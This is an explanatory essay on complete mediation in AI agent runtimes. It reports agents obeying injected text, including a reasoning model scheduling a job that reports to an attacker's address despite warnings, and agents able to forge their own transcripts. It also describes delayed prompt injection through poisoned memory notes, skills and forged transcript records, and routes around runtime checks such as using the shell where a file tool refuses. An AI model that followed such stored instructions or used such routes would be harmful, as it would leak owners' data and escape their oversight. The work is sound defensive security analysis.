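# Complete mediation in AI agent runtimes: checking every read and write of memory, skills, plugins and tool definitions

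## Agents that keep state, and why their stored files need checks

Complete mediation is the computer security principle that every access to a protected thing must pass through a check, whichever route the access takes. For an AI agent, protected things should include the stored files that shape what it does next, such as notes about its owner, saved instructions for recurring tasks and tool descriptions. An agent that runs for weeks accumulates many such files, and text from strangers can end up in them. The check belongs in the runtime, which some developers call a harness. This program assembles the language model's input, executes the model's requests and keeps the agent's stored files.

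### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so an agent's runtime gives it those abilities by running it in a loop. When a message arrives, the runtime assembles a context, which is all the text the model will receive: standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and any stored material the runtime adds. The model's output may be a plain reply, or it may contain a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments, such as a file-reading tool and the path of a tax document. The runtime parses the call, runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends the context back to the model. It repeats this until the model answers without calling a tool. *Agent loop*, from the documentation for the open-source runtime OpenClaw, describes the full sequence as intake,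 context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming the reply and saving the session.

The model therefore only proposes tool calls, and the runtime executes them. Owners of Hermes Agent, an open-source agent from the AI company Nous Research, often complain that they tell the agent to remember something, it confirms that it has, and the next session starts without the fact. According to Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the usual cause is that the model produced the confirmation but never called the memory tool, so nothing was saved to disk. Because execution is a separate step, a program outside the model can refuse a proposed call before it runs.

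### Always-on agents

The simplest agents start each task with no saved state and discard what they gathered when it ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026), a survey of 435 works, contrasts these with agents whose behaviour depends on state from before the current prompt or task. Its definition requires that state persist, but not that the agent run continuously. For example, a coding assistant that remembers a repository's conventions from one week to the next qualifies.

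OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are agents that keep state under any definition. The owner installs either one on their own machine, where it runs as a single long-lived process. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) treats the two as the standard cases because that one process holds the owner's messaging accounts, a long-term memory, skills that the agent writes for itself, a scheduler and access to the shell (the command line used to start other programs). The agent uses all of these under the owner's identity, so its emails go out in the owner's name and its shell commands can run with the owner's permissions.

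Nous Research's *The Agent That Grows With You* advertises "One agent, one memory, every surface", where the surfaces include Telegram, Discord, Slack, WhatsApp, Signal and email. The agent can therefore use on Telegram what its owner told it by email, but it can also use what other people told it. OpenClaw's published threat model treats every inbound channel as untrusted except the owner's paired direct messages, and OpenClaw runs group-chat sessions in a sandbox, which limits what a process can reach. But Maloyan and Namiot point out that both runtimes admit content from group channels, email, fetched web pages and shared documents into the same memory and skill stores that are read in the owner's private sessions.

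### What the runtime stores and loads

Long-term memory is text that the runtime keeps between sessions and puts into later contexts. Hermes Agent stores it in two files, one of up to 2,200 characters for the agent's notes and one of up to 1,375 for a profile of the user. A sample entry records that the user prefers concise responses. The runtime copies both files into the system prompt when a session starts and keeps that copy unchanged until the session ends, so new entries don't reach the system prompt until a later session. According to Nous Research, the agent saves entries without asking by default, and a background review after a turn may save more. Owners can turn on a setting that requires approval for each write.

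A skill is a saved set of instructions for one kind of task, which the runtime loads when the task comes up. In OpenClaw, a skill's main file is SKILL.md. The owner can get skills from the public registry ClawHub, or the agent can write them itself. One skill in the Hermes documentation, "blogwatcher", helps the agent follow news feeds. Skills are mostly prose, but they can include instructions to run programs. TechRadar's *What are OpenClaw Skills?* reports that OpenClaw advises treating third-party skills as untrusted code. It also reports that Cisco security researchers tested a third-party skill and found that it sent data out without the user's knowledge.

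Unlike a skill, which the model reads, a plugin is code that the runtime loads and executes to extend itself. According to Nous Research's *Memory Providers*, Hermes Agent ships with plugins such as RetainDB and ByteRover, each of which connects it to an external memory store in addition to the built-in files.

For each available tool, the runtime also sends the model a tool definition, which gives the tool's name, what it does and which arguments it accepts. The definition of the Hermes memory tool lists the actions "add", "patch" and "remove" and the two files they can change. If the owner disables both files, the runtime drops the definition from the context, and the model receives no sign that the tool exists. Because the model reads these definitions, whoever writes one can influence which tool the model calls and with what arguments.

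Some tool definitions come from outside the runtime. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common way for a runtime to connect to separate programs, called MCP servers, that supply tools. A calendar server, for example, might supply one tool that lists appointments and another that creates them. The server's operator writes both definitions, and the agent's owner may never look at them.

A scheduled job is a stored instruction that the runtime carries out at a set time. An owner can ask Hermes Agent in plain language to check Hacker News for AI news at nine every morning and send a summary by Telegram, and the agent creates the job itself. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, the runtime checks for due jobs every 60 seconds and runs each one in a fresh session, with any skills the owner or the agent attached to the job. The owner doesn't need to be present. By default, Nous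 Research stops scheduled runs from creating further jobs, to prevent runaway loops.

A hook is a fixed point at which the runtime calls additional code. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* gives the start of a session and a tool call as typical points. In Hermes Agent, a plugin can register a function for the "pre_tool_call" hook. Before executing a tool, the runtime passes the tool's name and arguments to this function, and it abandons the call if the function returns a block. Another hook lets a plugin replace a tool's result before the runtime adds it to the conversation. Nous Research's *Event Hooks* lists many hooks whose return value the runtime ignores, so they can be used for logging but not to block an action. In OpenClaw, the hook before a tool call can block it, but the hooks around compaction, which summarises a long conversation to save space, only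 observe.

### Prompt injection, immediate and delayed

The model receives its context as one run of text, which can include the owner's request, a web page the agent has just fetched and a note from last month. No mechanism in the model guarantees that it will treat the request as an instruction and the rest as information. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text that leads the model to follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the attacker places the text where the agent will read it, such as in an email or on a web page, rather than addressing the agent directly. Greshake and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in 2023 for an attack that takes effect within a single turn. For example, an agent summarises a page that contains an instruction to send a file somewhere, and the model immediately issues the call to send it.

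When an agent has storage, an attack can take effect later instead of immediately. Maloyan and Namiot call this a sleeper channel. Content from an outsider enters through one channel, and the runtime stores it as a memory, a skill, a scheduled job or a change to some other file. Later, with no further action by the attacker, a harmless event triggers the stored content, often through a different channel. The owner may ask a question that leads the runtime to retrieve the poisoned note, or one of the agent's background routines may pick it up. Sometimes the agent isn't involved in the final step. For example, if an attacker's text has led the agent to add a line to the owner's shell configuration, that line runs when the owner next opens a terminal.

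Maloyan and Namiot open with a scenario they call plausible but fictional. Alice runs an always-on agent on her laptop that can also be reached through a Telegram group. Another member of the group openly asks the agent to add a skill called "morning news". The agent adds it, and the skill works as expected. Three weeks later, Alice emails the agent to ask for a summary of her taxes. She gets the summary, but the agent also sends the fifty most recent emails in her inbox to an address she doesn't know. The group member has not contacted the agent since requesting the skill.

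The story does not describe the mechanism. The simplest reading is that the skill contained a second instruction that took effect only when a request involved email or money. How easily this could happen in a real installation depends on the configuration. Maloyan and Namiot traced the path in the OpenClaw source code of 27 April 2026. A group-chat session can write a skill into the folder from which the owner's main session loads skills, but only if the owner has changed a workspace setting from its default of "none" to read and write access. They did not establish how readily particular models would write a skill that leaks data, and they left measuring attack success to a later study. For these two runtimes, the case for taking delayed injection seriously therefore rests more on what the code permits than on measured attacks.

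### What a check on the current message misses

Suppose Alice's runtime carefully inspects every incoming message. On the day of the theft, it finds nothing wrong with her request for a tax summary, which is legitimate and comes through her own email account. A check on whether the agent may send email would also pass, since sending email is part of its job. Neither check would catch the harmful instruction, because it came from a file.

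Ding and colleagues argue that if an agent resets after each task, a clean prompt and authorised tool calls are enough for a designer to conclude that it is well behaved. That conclusion no longer follows once stored content can shape the agent's next action, and filtering the current prompt does not repair harm already in storage.

Alice's runtime had at least two earlier chances to intervene. On Monday, it could have refused to save the skill, or saved it with a record that the request came from a stranger in a group chat. Three weeks later, it could have checked that record when it loaded the skill into a session with access to her inbox. Writes and reads of storage are therefore natural places for a check. The runtime can identify the content's source when writing it, but not what the content will later influence. By the time it reads the content back, it can detect what the agent is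 doing, but it can identify the source only if that information was preserved.

Both products do part of this. Nous Research describes a scan that rejects a new memory entry if it matches known patterns of injection or credential theft, or if it contains invisible characters. Because the scan looks for text that resembles an attack, it will probably miss an ordinary sentence with the wrong payment address in it. For reads, OpenClaw documents a rule that the runtime leaves a memory file out of the automatic context if the file is recorded as untrusted. This rule may be a recent addition, because Maloyan and Namiot found no enforcement-grade tracking of origins in either runtime's April code.

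### Why a rule in the prompt is not a check

A simpler remedy is to tell the model to be careful, as OpenClaw does. It wraps outside content in markers with a unique identifier and puts a security notice in front. But the model receives the notice and the attacker's text in the same context, and it may not follow the notice. Maloyan and Namiot found that, in the April code, no later step in the runtime checked the origin information in the wrapper. If the model disregards the notice, the tool call goes ahead.

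They also ran a small test in which they gave a reasoning model OpenClaw's warning word for word, a recalled memory note that contained an attacker's web address inside the usual markers, and a request from the owner to set up the health check described in the note. In 19 of 20 runs, the model produced a valid call that would have scheduled a job reporting to the attacker's address. In the other run, it returned an empty object. A two-stage version of the test gave the attacker's result in 7 of 10 runs. Because the test used one unnamed model and one attack, the results are weak evidence of how often such warnings fail in general, but they show that a warning in the context does not stop the call by itself. Maloyan and Namiot cite larger experiments by Nasr and colleagues, in which attackers who adapted to such defences succeeded at least 90% of the time across twelve settings. They treat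 this only as supporting evidence because the experiments concerned jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), not the origin of stored data.

Warnings are still worth having if they lower the rate of bad calls. When a hook is used to block tool calls, however, the runtime runs the hook's code whatever the model has produced, and the tool does not run if the code returns a refusal. An attacker may still find a fault in the code or a route that avoids it, but cannot get past it just by writing a persuasive email.

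Routes around a check are the larger worry in practice. OpenClaw's April code already had one real check outside the model, which required the owner to approve shell commands on the host machine. Maloyan and Namiot note that this check did not cover the scheduler, memory or skill writing, and that it identified requests by tool, not by the source of the data behind them. An attacker who cannot get a shell command approved can try to write a memory entry instead. Security engineers have long used the term "reference monitor" for a checking mechanism that leaves no such route open and that the program it controls cannot alter.

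## What complete mediation means

### Anderson's three requirements

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them wrote their own programs. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the machine. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that these defences did nothing to stop a legitimate user's program from taking control of the operating system. An always-on agent presents a similar problem, because it has legitimate access to its owner's resources while a stranger's text may be directing its actions.

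The panel proposed checking every reference a program makes to a file, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson called this a reference monitor. The list can be a table with a row for each subject (a user or program), a column for each object (such as a file) and the permitted operations in each cell.

Anderson set three requirements for the hardware and software that make the comparison. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can disable it. It must always run, and it must be small enough to analyse and test in full, because otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly and always runs.

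Because the mechanism must always run, Anderson counts any program that designers exempt from the check as part of the security apparatus. That program must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. In current terms, it joins the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security claims to hold.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read or write a device, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating all of GCOS III as the checking mechanism would not have met the requirements either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had already broken into it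 several times.

### Saltzer and Schroeder's principle

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, gave eight design principles for protection mechanisms, including complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They wrote that the principle applies during initialization, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation, and that it requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They also advised designers to be sceptical of proposals to save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the system must update every remembered result when someone's authority changes.

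Recovery is easy to overlook in an agent. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) inserted a forged record into a saved transcript to test three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the session resumed, all three loaded the forgery as a message from the user. A check on incoming messages would not have caught it, because it came from a file that the runtime trusts when it restarts.

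Identifying the source of a request is also harder than it was on a time-sharing machine, where each program ran for a known user. An agent's tool call always comes from the owner's agent, even when a stranger's email supplied the web address in it. If the runtime records only that the owner's agent made the call, it identifies the source in the 1975 sense but omits the more important fact that the address came from a stranger.

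### A definition with four parameters

Both texts leave it to the designer to say what counts as an access. For an agent runtime, a claim of complete mediation has four parameters:

- The subjects are the parties whose accesses count. They might be the model acting through tool calls, or they might also include plugins, scheduled jobs and every other process on the machine.
- The operations are what those parties do to artifacts, such as creating a skill or retrieving a memory. An artifact is any piece of content that the runtime can put before the model.
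- The boundary is the line that an operation must cross to count as an access. Examples are the interface of one tool, the edge of a folder on disk and the edge of the agent's process.
- The check is the procedure that must run, including the information it receives and whether it can refuse.

Mediation is complete for a given choice of these four if the check always finishes before the operation takes effect and a refusal always prevents the operation. This must hold for each of the subjects and operations, and for every path across the boundary.

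A developer's claim of complete mediation is neither true nor false until she specifies the subjects, the operations, the boundary and what the check must establish. Suppose she puts a hook in her runtime's memory tool and claims that the runtime mediates memory completely. The claim is true if the only subject is the model, the only operation is writing and the boundary is the memory tool's interface. It is false if the subjects include a plugin that writes to the memory file directly, or if the operations include reading and the runtime copies memories into the context without calling the hook. It is also false if the boundary is the file on disk, because the model can edit that file with a shell command. And if the check must establish who supplied the text, a hook that receives only the text cannot perform it.

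Maloyan and Namiot fix most of these parameters in their design, which requires every read or write of an artifact to pass through one of ten hooks. When the agent saves or retrieves a memory, an update hook records where the content came from but never blocks the operation. When the agent runs a shell command or sends a message, a gate hook can block the action. They therefore claim that the runtime records every access but can block only certain actions.

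Where a runtime should check an agent's actions depends on the policy. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tests a client's websites and may send GET and HEAD requests but not POST requests. A check in the operating system's kernel can restrict the destination of an encrypted connection, but it cannot read the HTTP method, which is encrypted. A rule about methods needs a check where the request is readable, such as in a wrapper around the tool or in an HTTP proxy.

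### Properties that resemble it

A system can log every access without refusing any. Saltzer and Schroeder compare such a system to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. A thief can get the papers, but the owner will notice the damage. They considered this a weak substitute for prevention in computers, where a clever attacker can undo the damage and the records of it. *Metis* (2026) describes an agent runtime with the same limit, which emits an event whenever text passes between an agent and the sub-agents it starts. The paper acknowledges that "visibility is not a defense" against indirect prompt injection.

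Complete mediation can use several checks instead of a single choke point. Li and colleagues found that the coding agents they tested placed access checks in individual tools, so a file write that the file tool refused went through when the agent used the shell. The shell's route to the file lacked a check, and separate checks on the two routes could have closed the gap as well as one shared check. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) showed that several monitors running together enforce the combination of their policies. Conversely, a single choke point does not guarantee complete mediation. For example, a plugin that opens its own network connection bypasses a gateway that receives every tool call. A single choke point does, however, leave people less code to verify.

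Tamper-resistance means protecting the check itself from changes. Schneider treats complete mediation as a way to ensure that the monitor's input is correct and complete, and isolation as a way to keep the monitored program from changing the monitor's state or rules. A runtime could call its hook before every tool call but keep the hook's rules in a file that the agent can edit. One edit to those rules could make the protection worthless, even though mediation would still be complete. If the edit removed the hook's registration instead, mediation would no longer be complete.

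Saltzer and Schroeder use "confinement" for letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing the data. Agent developers usually use the word for a sandbox around the whole process. A sandbox that gives the agent a memory folder permits every write to that folder, whether the text came from the owner or from a stranger in a group chat. Li and colleagues criticise current defences in general for enclosing the agent but leaving its interior unprotected. But mediation often depends on confinement. Saltzer and Schroeder describe protecting an object as building an impenetrable wall around it, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. A hook resembles the guard, and its mediation can be complete only if something else blocks every other route to the object.

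Finally, the policy that the monitor enforces may be wrong. David and colleagues' formal guarantee does not cover mistakes in writing the policy, and their website example shows how such mistakes arise. The client authorises tests on all subdomains of its site, but one subdomain may lead to servers that belong to another company. If the policy permits that subdomain, a monitor that checks every request will still let the agent attack the other company's servers.

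### Hard cases

Reusing an owner's earlier approval of a skill is compatible with complete mediation if the runtime checks the saved approval at every access and discards it when anything it depended on has changed. Those dependencies include the skill's text, any files the text refers to and the owner's permissions.

The saved decision must also be about the same operation. *PACE* (2026) describes a mail skill whose code always calls a function that sends an email, and whose written instructions tell the model how to compose the body. A harmless version gives a fixed template, while a malicious one tells the model to copy a password or other credential from its context into the body. Both versions have the same code and interface, so approval based on those cannot tell them apart. The actual body exists only just before the tool runs, when a hook can still stop the call. Maloyan and Namiot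 therefore specify that approval to load a skill does not authorise what the skill does later.

Discarding a saved decision may come too late for content already in use. Hermes Agent works from a copy of its memory made at the start of the session, so an entry the owner deletes mid-session still reaches the model. Saltzer and Schroeder saw the same dilemma with open files, where letting the current user finish may be unacceptable and cutting them off may be very disruptive. A definition cannot settle this, but to apply one, the designer must say whether the operation is loading the memory once or supplying it to the model at every turn.

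A hook that records but never refuses is enough if a later gate hook uses the record before anything harmful takes effect. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) supplied the theory for this case by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. One of its policies forbids any login for three units of time after a failure. The monitor cannot prevent the failure or the passage of time, but it can observe both and refuse logins until the time is up. Similarly, a runtime cannot stop a stranger from writing an email, but it can record the email's origin and later refuse to send files because of it. OpenClaw's wrapper around outside content had no such later gate in the April code.

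If a hook times out and lets the call through, the access takes effect before the check has finished, so mediation is incomplete. The developer could rewrite the policy to allow any call that gets no answer within five seconds. Mediation would then technically be complete, but an attacker who can slow the hook down, perhaps with a very long input, could get permission whenever they wanted. The alternative is to fail closed, which means denying an operation when the check cannot finish. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports this choice, because users quickly notice a fault that denies legitimate access, whereas a fault that grants improper access can go unnoticed in normal use. However, failing closed means that a broken hook stops the agent from working.

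Many runtimes let plugins register hooks, but the runtime has to read some configuration before it can load a plugin and register its hooks. Complete mediation covers initialization, so that early read counts as an access. The developer can start the check earlier or exempt the early files, which then become part of the trusted computing base under Anderson's condition for exemptions. The exemption is reasonable only if the agent cannot change those files without passing a check. Otherwise, text from a stranger can lead the agent to edit a startup file, and the runtime will load the edit the next time it starts, before any hook exists.

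When an agent searches a public registry for a skill that converts currencies, the query alters no file on either machine, but the search terms leave the owner's computer and may contain private information. The results then enter the model's context, where a description written by a stranger can influence the next tool call. Maloyan and Namiot's definition covers this query, unlike one limited to operations that change stored state, because it counts tool definitions as artifacts and requires hooks on reads as well as writes.

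### Why every access has to pass the check

Complete mediation matters because a check can refuse only the accesses that reach it. For example, a strict policy on the memory tool does not stop the agent from editing a memory file through the shell.

The argument for complete mediation also assumes that one unchecked access can undo the protection gained by checking all the others. That access may carry out the forbidden operation directly, or it may change something that later checks rely on, such as the list of trusted senders. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this by asking whether a user named O'Hara could gain access to a certain file. Looking up his permissions isn't enough, because he may be able to change them, or to change who may change them. An agent's configuration files can create the same kind of chain.

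Complete mediation also rests on an often unstated premise that an attacker chooses the route. Anderson observed that the designers of commercial systems had assumed a benign environment, so their controls dealt with accidents. Checking 99 routes out of 100 may prevent most accidental harm, but an attacker who finds the unchecked route can use it every time.

It follows that a designer who wants to guarantee a policy over a set of accesses must check every access in that set. Incomplete checks can still reduce risk, particularly against attackers who do not look for gaps. The argument is also weaker where each access can do only limited harm. If a payment is capped at ten dollars and cannot affect later payments, failing to check one costs at most ten dollars. Text stored in an agent is seldom independent in this way, because one saved instruction can influence many later sessions.

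### Two objections

Saltzer and Schroeder conceded much of the objection that completeness is unattainable because nobody can list every route through a large program. They called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which a designer can prove she has met only by showing that she has anticipated every threat. They knew of no complete method for building a large general-purpose system without security flaws, and they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. When part of a system violates a principle, the designer should review that part and either account for the trouble or show that it does not matter.

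Complete mediation is possible over a small set of operations. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a processor that checks every memory reference against a register holding the limits of the current program's area. The program has no other path to memory, so the check is complete. An agent with a shell has many more paths to a file, and native code and side channels add routes that runtime hooks may never cover. A designer can always make a claim of complete mediation true by narrowing it, for instance to shell commands alone, as with OpenClaw's approval step, but she may lose the protection she wanted.

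David and colleagues state completeness as an assumption. They prove that whatever the model does, the effects their monitor lets through will satisfy the operator's rules, provided that every effect in the modelled set reaches the monitor before it happens and cannot happen after a refusal. The proof assistant Lean checks the core of the derivation, but not whether a real runtime meets this condition. Someone must establish that for each deployment. Stating the assumption is more useful than claiming complete mediation outright or abandoning it, because the person who installs the system then knows what remains to be shown.

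Rarity is a poor reason to exempt an access from checking, despite the objection that checking rare or harmless accesses wastes time. Saltzer and Schroeder note that normal use seldom includes attempts to use improper paths, so a fault on such a path can go unnoticed until someone looks for it.

A better reason to skip a check is that skipping it does no harm, and Schneider gives an exact condition for this. A monitor's internal state summarizes what has happened so far. The system doesn't have to send the monitor a permitted step that would leave this state unchanged. Memory protection hardware uses this condition to interrupt the program only on references that need attention. The filter that selects those references then needs protection too, because a program that corrupts it can avoid the monitor.

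Whether the catalogue query needs a check depends on what the monitor tracks. If the monitor only counts outgoing payments, the query can skip the check because it doesn't change that count. But if the monitor tracks which strangers' text has entered the context, the query changes the monitor's state even though it changes no file. Designers who want to base decisions on the origin of text therefore have to handle many reads that would be harmless under a simpler policy.

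### What a complete check still cannot enforce

Some policies remain out of reach even if the monitor observes every step. Schneider studied monitors that watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. He represented the program by the set Π of all its possible executions, where each execution σ is a finite or infinite sequence of steps. Such a monitor can enforce a policy only if there is a test p with these properties:

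- Π satisfies the policy exactly when p(σ) is true for every execution σ in Π. The monitor can therefore judge each execution without reference to the others.
- If p(τ) is false for a finite execution τ, then p(τσ) is false for every continuation σ. No later step can repair a violation.
- If p(σ) is false, then p is already false for some finite beginning of σ. Every violation shows itself after a finite number of steps.

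Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. In Schneider's example, a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks any attempt to send in the second state. The rule works only if the definition of sending includes every way the program can send, and Schneider warns that some of those ways may be hard to find. Anyone who claims complete mediation must likewise define the operations it covers to include every way of performing them.

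Information flow is not a safety property. Whether Alice's outgoing email reveals her income depends on whether the text would have been different if her income were different, but a monitor observes only the email the agent actually wrote. Monitors therefore enforce a stricter rule, such as no outgoing email once the tax file is in the context. Schneider notes that the stricter rule may forbid harmless executions. In the extreme case, a monitor satisfies the rule by forbidding every execution. A check based on the origin of content faces the same trade-off, since it may refuse an action because a stranger's text was in the context, even if that text did not influence the action.

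A monitor that can only stop actions also has difficulty guaranteeing that something will happen. It can prevent an agent from sending the wrong reminder, but it cannot make the agent send the right one. Adding a deadline turns the guarantee into a safety property, but the monitor still cannot enforce it because it cannot stop the clock. Basin and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires a delivery within three time units of each request. After a request and three clock ticks without a delivery, the policy has not been violated, so the monitor has no grounds to stop the program. The fourth tick violates the policy, and the monitor can only observe it. Basin and colleagues therefore replaced Schneider's condition with a stricter one, under which every violation must already be irreparable at some step that the monitor could have prevented.

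Monitors can enforce more policies if they can change what a program does as well as stop it. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) analyses monitors that can stop a program, suppress one of its actions while it continues, or insert actions of their own. David and colleagues note that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. One example is a rule that an agent must either make a payment and file a receipt or do neither. The payment violates the rule until the receipt is filed, but filing it repairs the violation, so the rule fails Schneider's second condition. An editing monitor can hold back the payment until the agent also tries to file the receipt, and then carry out both. This fails if the agent needs a confirmation number from the payment to write the receipt, and agents' tool calls often depend on earlier results in this way.

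## Which artifacts count, and the ways they are read and written

To mediate every access, a developer needs a list of the artifacts and a list of the ways the runtime reads and writes them. The second list is harder to complete because it includes more than tool calls. A runtime also reads stored text when it starts a session, searches memory, summarises a long conversation, resumes an old one or refreshes a server's list of tools, and a hook on tool calls does not run for any of these reads.

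### What the set contains

Maloyan and Namiot define the set as every byte the runtime can expose to the model. They divide it into three classes:

- Durable inputs are mostly stored content, such as memories, skills, plugins, entries for MCP servers, tool definitions, configuration, contacts and any file outside the agent's scratch space. The class also includes details of the machine that the runtime may copy into a context, such as the clipboard.
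- Transient inputs belong to the running session. They include the system prompt, earlier turns, tool results, the agent's plan and summaries of the conversation so far.
- Model-emitted artifacts are the text of each tool call and the arguments in it.

The word "can" makes this set large. Even a tax document the agent has never opened is an artifact, because one call to the file tool would put it in the context.

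Plugins fit the definition less well because the model normally never reads their code, but including them is still sensible because that code can determine what text the model receives. Scheduled jobs meet the definition, since a job's instruction reaches the model when the job runs. Maloyan and Namiot do not name scheduled jobs in the set, although their design does control changes to these jobs.

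Some stored state affects an agent's actions without appearing in the model's context. Ding and colleagues use "persistent state" for a wider collection that includes permissions, credentials and the conditions under which an agent acts unprompted. A saved permission that the model never sees can still let a tool call through. Maloyan and Namiot's set covers a permission stored in a file on the owner's machine, but may not cover one held by a remote service.

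### Why the model's own text is included

Suppose a stranger's email has left a note in memory that invoices now go to a new address. Weeks later, the model writes a tool call that sends an invoice there. The model is the call's immediate author and uses its own words, so a check that searches the call for the stranger's sentences finds none.

Maloyan and Namiot call this paraphrase laundering, and they include tool-call text in the set to prevent it. The text has no source tag of its own because no outside channel delivered it. It inherits the provenance of everything in the context when the model wrote it, including the note from the stranger's email, so the stranger remains recorded as a source even if the model rewords the note.

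This approach needs no judgement about which sentence influenced which word, but it can lead to the needless refusals discussed earlier.

### What stays outside

Maloyan and Namiot leave several components out of the set: the model's weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the units the model processes), the random number generator used in sampling, the weights of any component that chooses between models, and the structure of the search index for stored notes. They treat these as the owner's own and assume that an attacker cannot influence them, so these components are part of the trusted computing base.

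The search index contains both artifacts and trusted parts. An entry that the runtime saved from an email is an artifact and keeps the email's provenance, while the data structure that arranges the entries is trusted.

If the owner trained the model further on the agent's own transcripts, the assumption about the weights would probably fail. Any text from strangers in those transcripts would change the weights, and its source tag cannot be carried over into them.

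### Memory

Several parties can write to an agent's memory. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary IBM report, lists the agent itself, its user, other agents and an organisation that publishes rules for its agents. Outsiders can write to memory through these parties. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) considers user input, tool results and messages from other agents as channels into memory.

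Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has two kinds of memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, people write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions. The agent writes "auto memory" notes for itself unless the owner turns the feature off. A team usually shares a project's CLAUDE.md through the code repository, so anyone whose changes the team accepts can write to it. The file can import other files, which can import more, up to four steps away. If it imports the project's README, everyone who edits the README also writes to the agent's memory.

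Claude Code reads much of this without a tool call. At the start of a session, it loads the full CLAUDE.md files from the working folder and the folders above it, and the first 200 lines or 25KB of the agent's index of notes, whichever is shorter. The agent opens its more detailed notes with the ordinary file tools, so a hook on tool calls does catch those reads.

A CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder falls between these cases. Claude Code loads it when the agent reads any other file in that subfolder. The tool call names only the file the agent asked to read, so a hook that receives only the call's arguments would miss the CLAUDE.md file. Anthropic provides a separate hook for logging which instruction files load, when and why.

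Runtimes can also retrieve memories by similarity. The runtime turns the current request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares it with the lists for stored notes, and adds the closest notes to the context. If this happens before the runtime calls the model, there is no tool call to check.

Whoever writes a note can influence this search. Li and colleagues point out that a note described as relevant to all tasks will come up every time. Notes can also push each other out of the results. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of an old preference, "always target Java 11", that stops appearing because a week of long tool records matches every request more closely. A log of the notes that reached the model would show the tool records but not the preference.

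Li and colleagues tested how written notes return in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. They started each run in a fresh container without internet access and connected all three products to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. In scripted runs, a program issued fixed tool calls in place of the model, which showed what the runtime allows regardless of what a model decides. In other runs, the model made its own choices, and they repeated each of those tests five times.

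In the scripted runs of all three products, text the agent wrote to a memory file appeared in the model's input in the next session. A note in the user-level file appeared in every project, so an agent that saves something from one client's repository there will carry it into work for other clients. Deleting the memory file left the note's text in the session transcript.

These results concern loading, not obedience. They show that stored notes reach the model, but not how often the model follows a harmful one.

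### Saved conversations

A transcript becomes an input when the owner resumes the session, even though it looks like a log. The forged transcript record described earlier reached the model as a user message in all eight runs with each product. As a control, Li and colleagues also tried a record in the wrong format, which each product ignored in all six runs. The products therefore selected records by format and did not check where they came from. Li and colleagues' first forgery had the wrong format, and that result alone would have suggested that all three products rejected forgeries.

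In bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could forge their own transcripts by rewriting the files. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt only because a filter rejected a particular shell construction, and it did not protect the transcript file itself.

Li and colleagues judge that none of the behaviours they found is an exploit, since each requires write access to the user's files. Outsiders usually lack that access, but the agent often has it, so a stranger's email could in principle lead the agent to add a record that later appears as the owner's words. Li and colleagues did not measure how often such an attack would succeed.

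Resuming a session restores more than the conversation. In Claude Code, a scheduled task survived the resume, although it did not fire within 200 seconds when Claude Code ran without its interactive interface. The permission mode did not carry over in any of the three products. Transcripts also keep text from outside sources. In all 15 runs, a page the agent had fetched through the shell was still in the transcript after the task.

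A transcript can contain both text from the owner and pages written by strangers, so a single source tag for the whole transcript would mislabel some of it. A runtime can avoid this by tagging each record separately and storing the tags where the agent cannot edit them.

### Skills and plugins

A skill's writers can include its publisher, the owner and the agent. The publisher can change a skill after people have installed it, and Li and colleagues note that skill packages have no reliable way to pin a version.

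The runtime reads different parts of a skill at different times. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts one-line descriptions of the available skills into the context before the user types anything, and loads a skill's full content only when the agent uses it. An owner can keep a skill out of this list, so that none of it enters the context until the owner invokes it by name.

A skill's description can therefore influence sessions in which the agent never uses the skill. The description might present the skill as the right choice for anything involving money, and the model would read that claim while deciding how to handle an invoice. The skill's body has no influence until the runtime loads it, and then it supplies the instructions for the task.

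For this reason, Maloyan and Namiot register a skill's manifest (the information about the skill) and its body (the instructions) as two artifacts. With a single record, the runtime would have to count the body as an influence on sessions that had loaded only the description. Separate records also help when one part changes. A stranger might persuade the agent to rewrite a skill's body without changing the owner's description, and the description's clean record would then not cover the new instructions.

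In the strictest version of Maloyan and Namiot's design, the manifest also lists the kinds of action the skill may attempt. A trusted party signs this list when the owner installs the skill, and changing the list is itself an action that needs permission. Without that rule, a skill that the agent can edit could grant itself wider powers.

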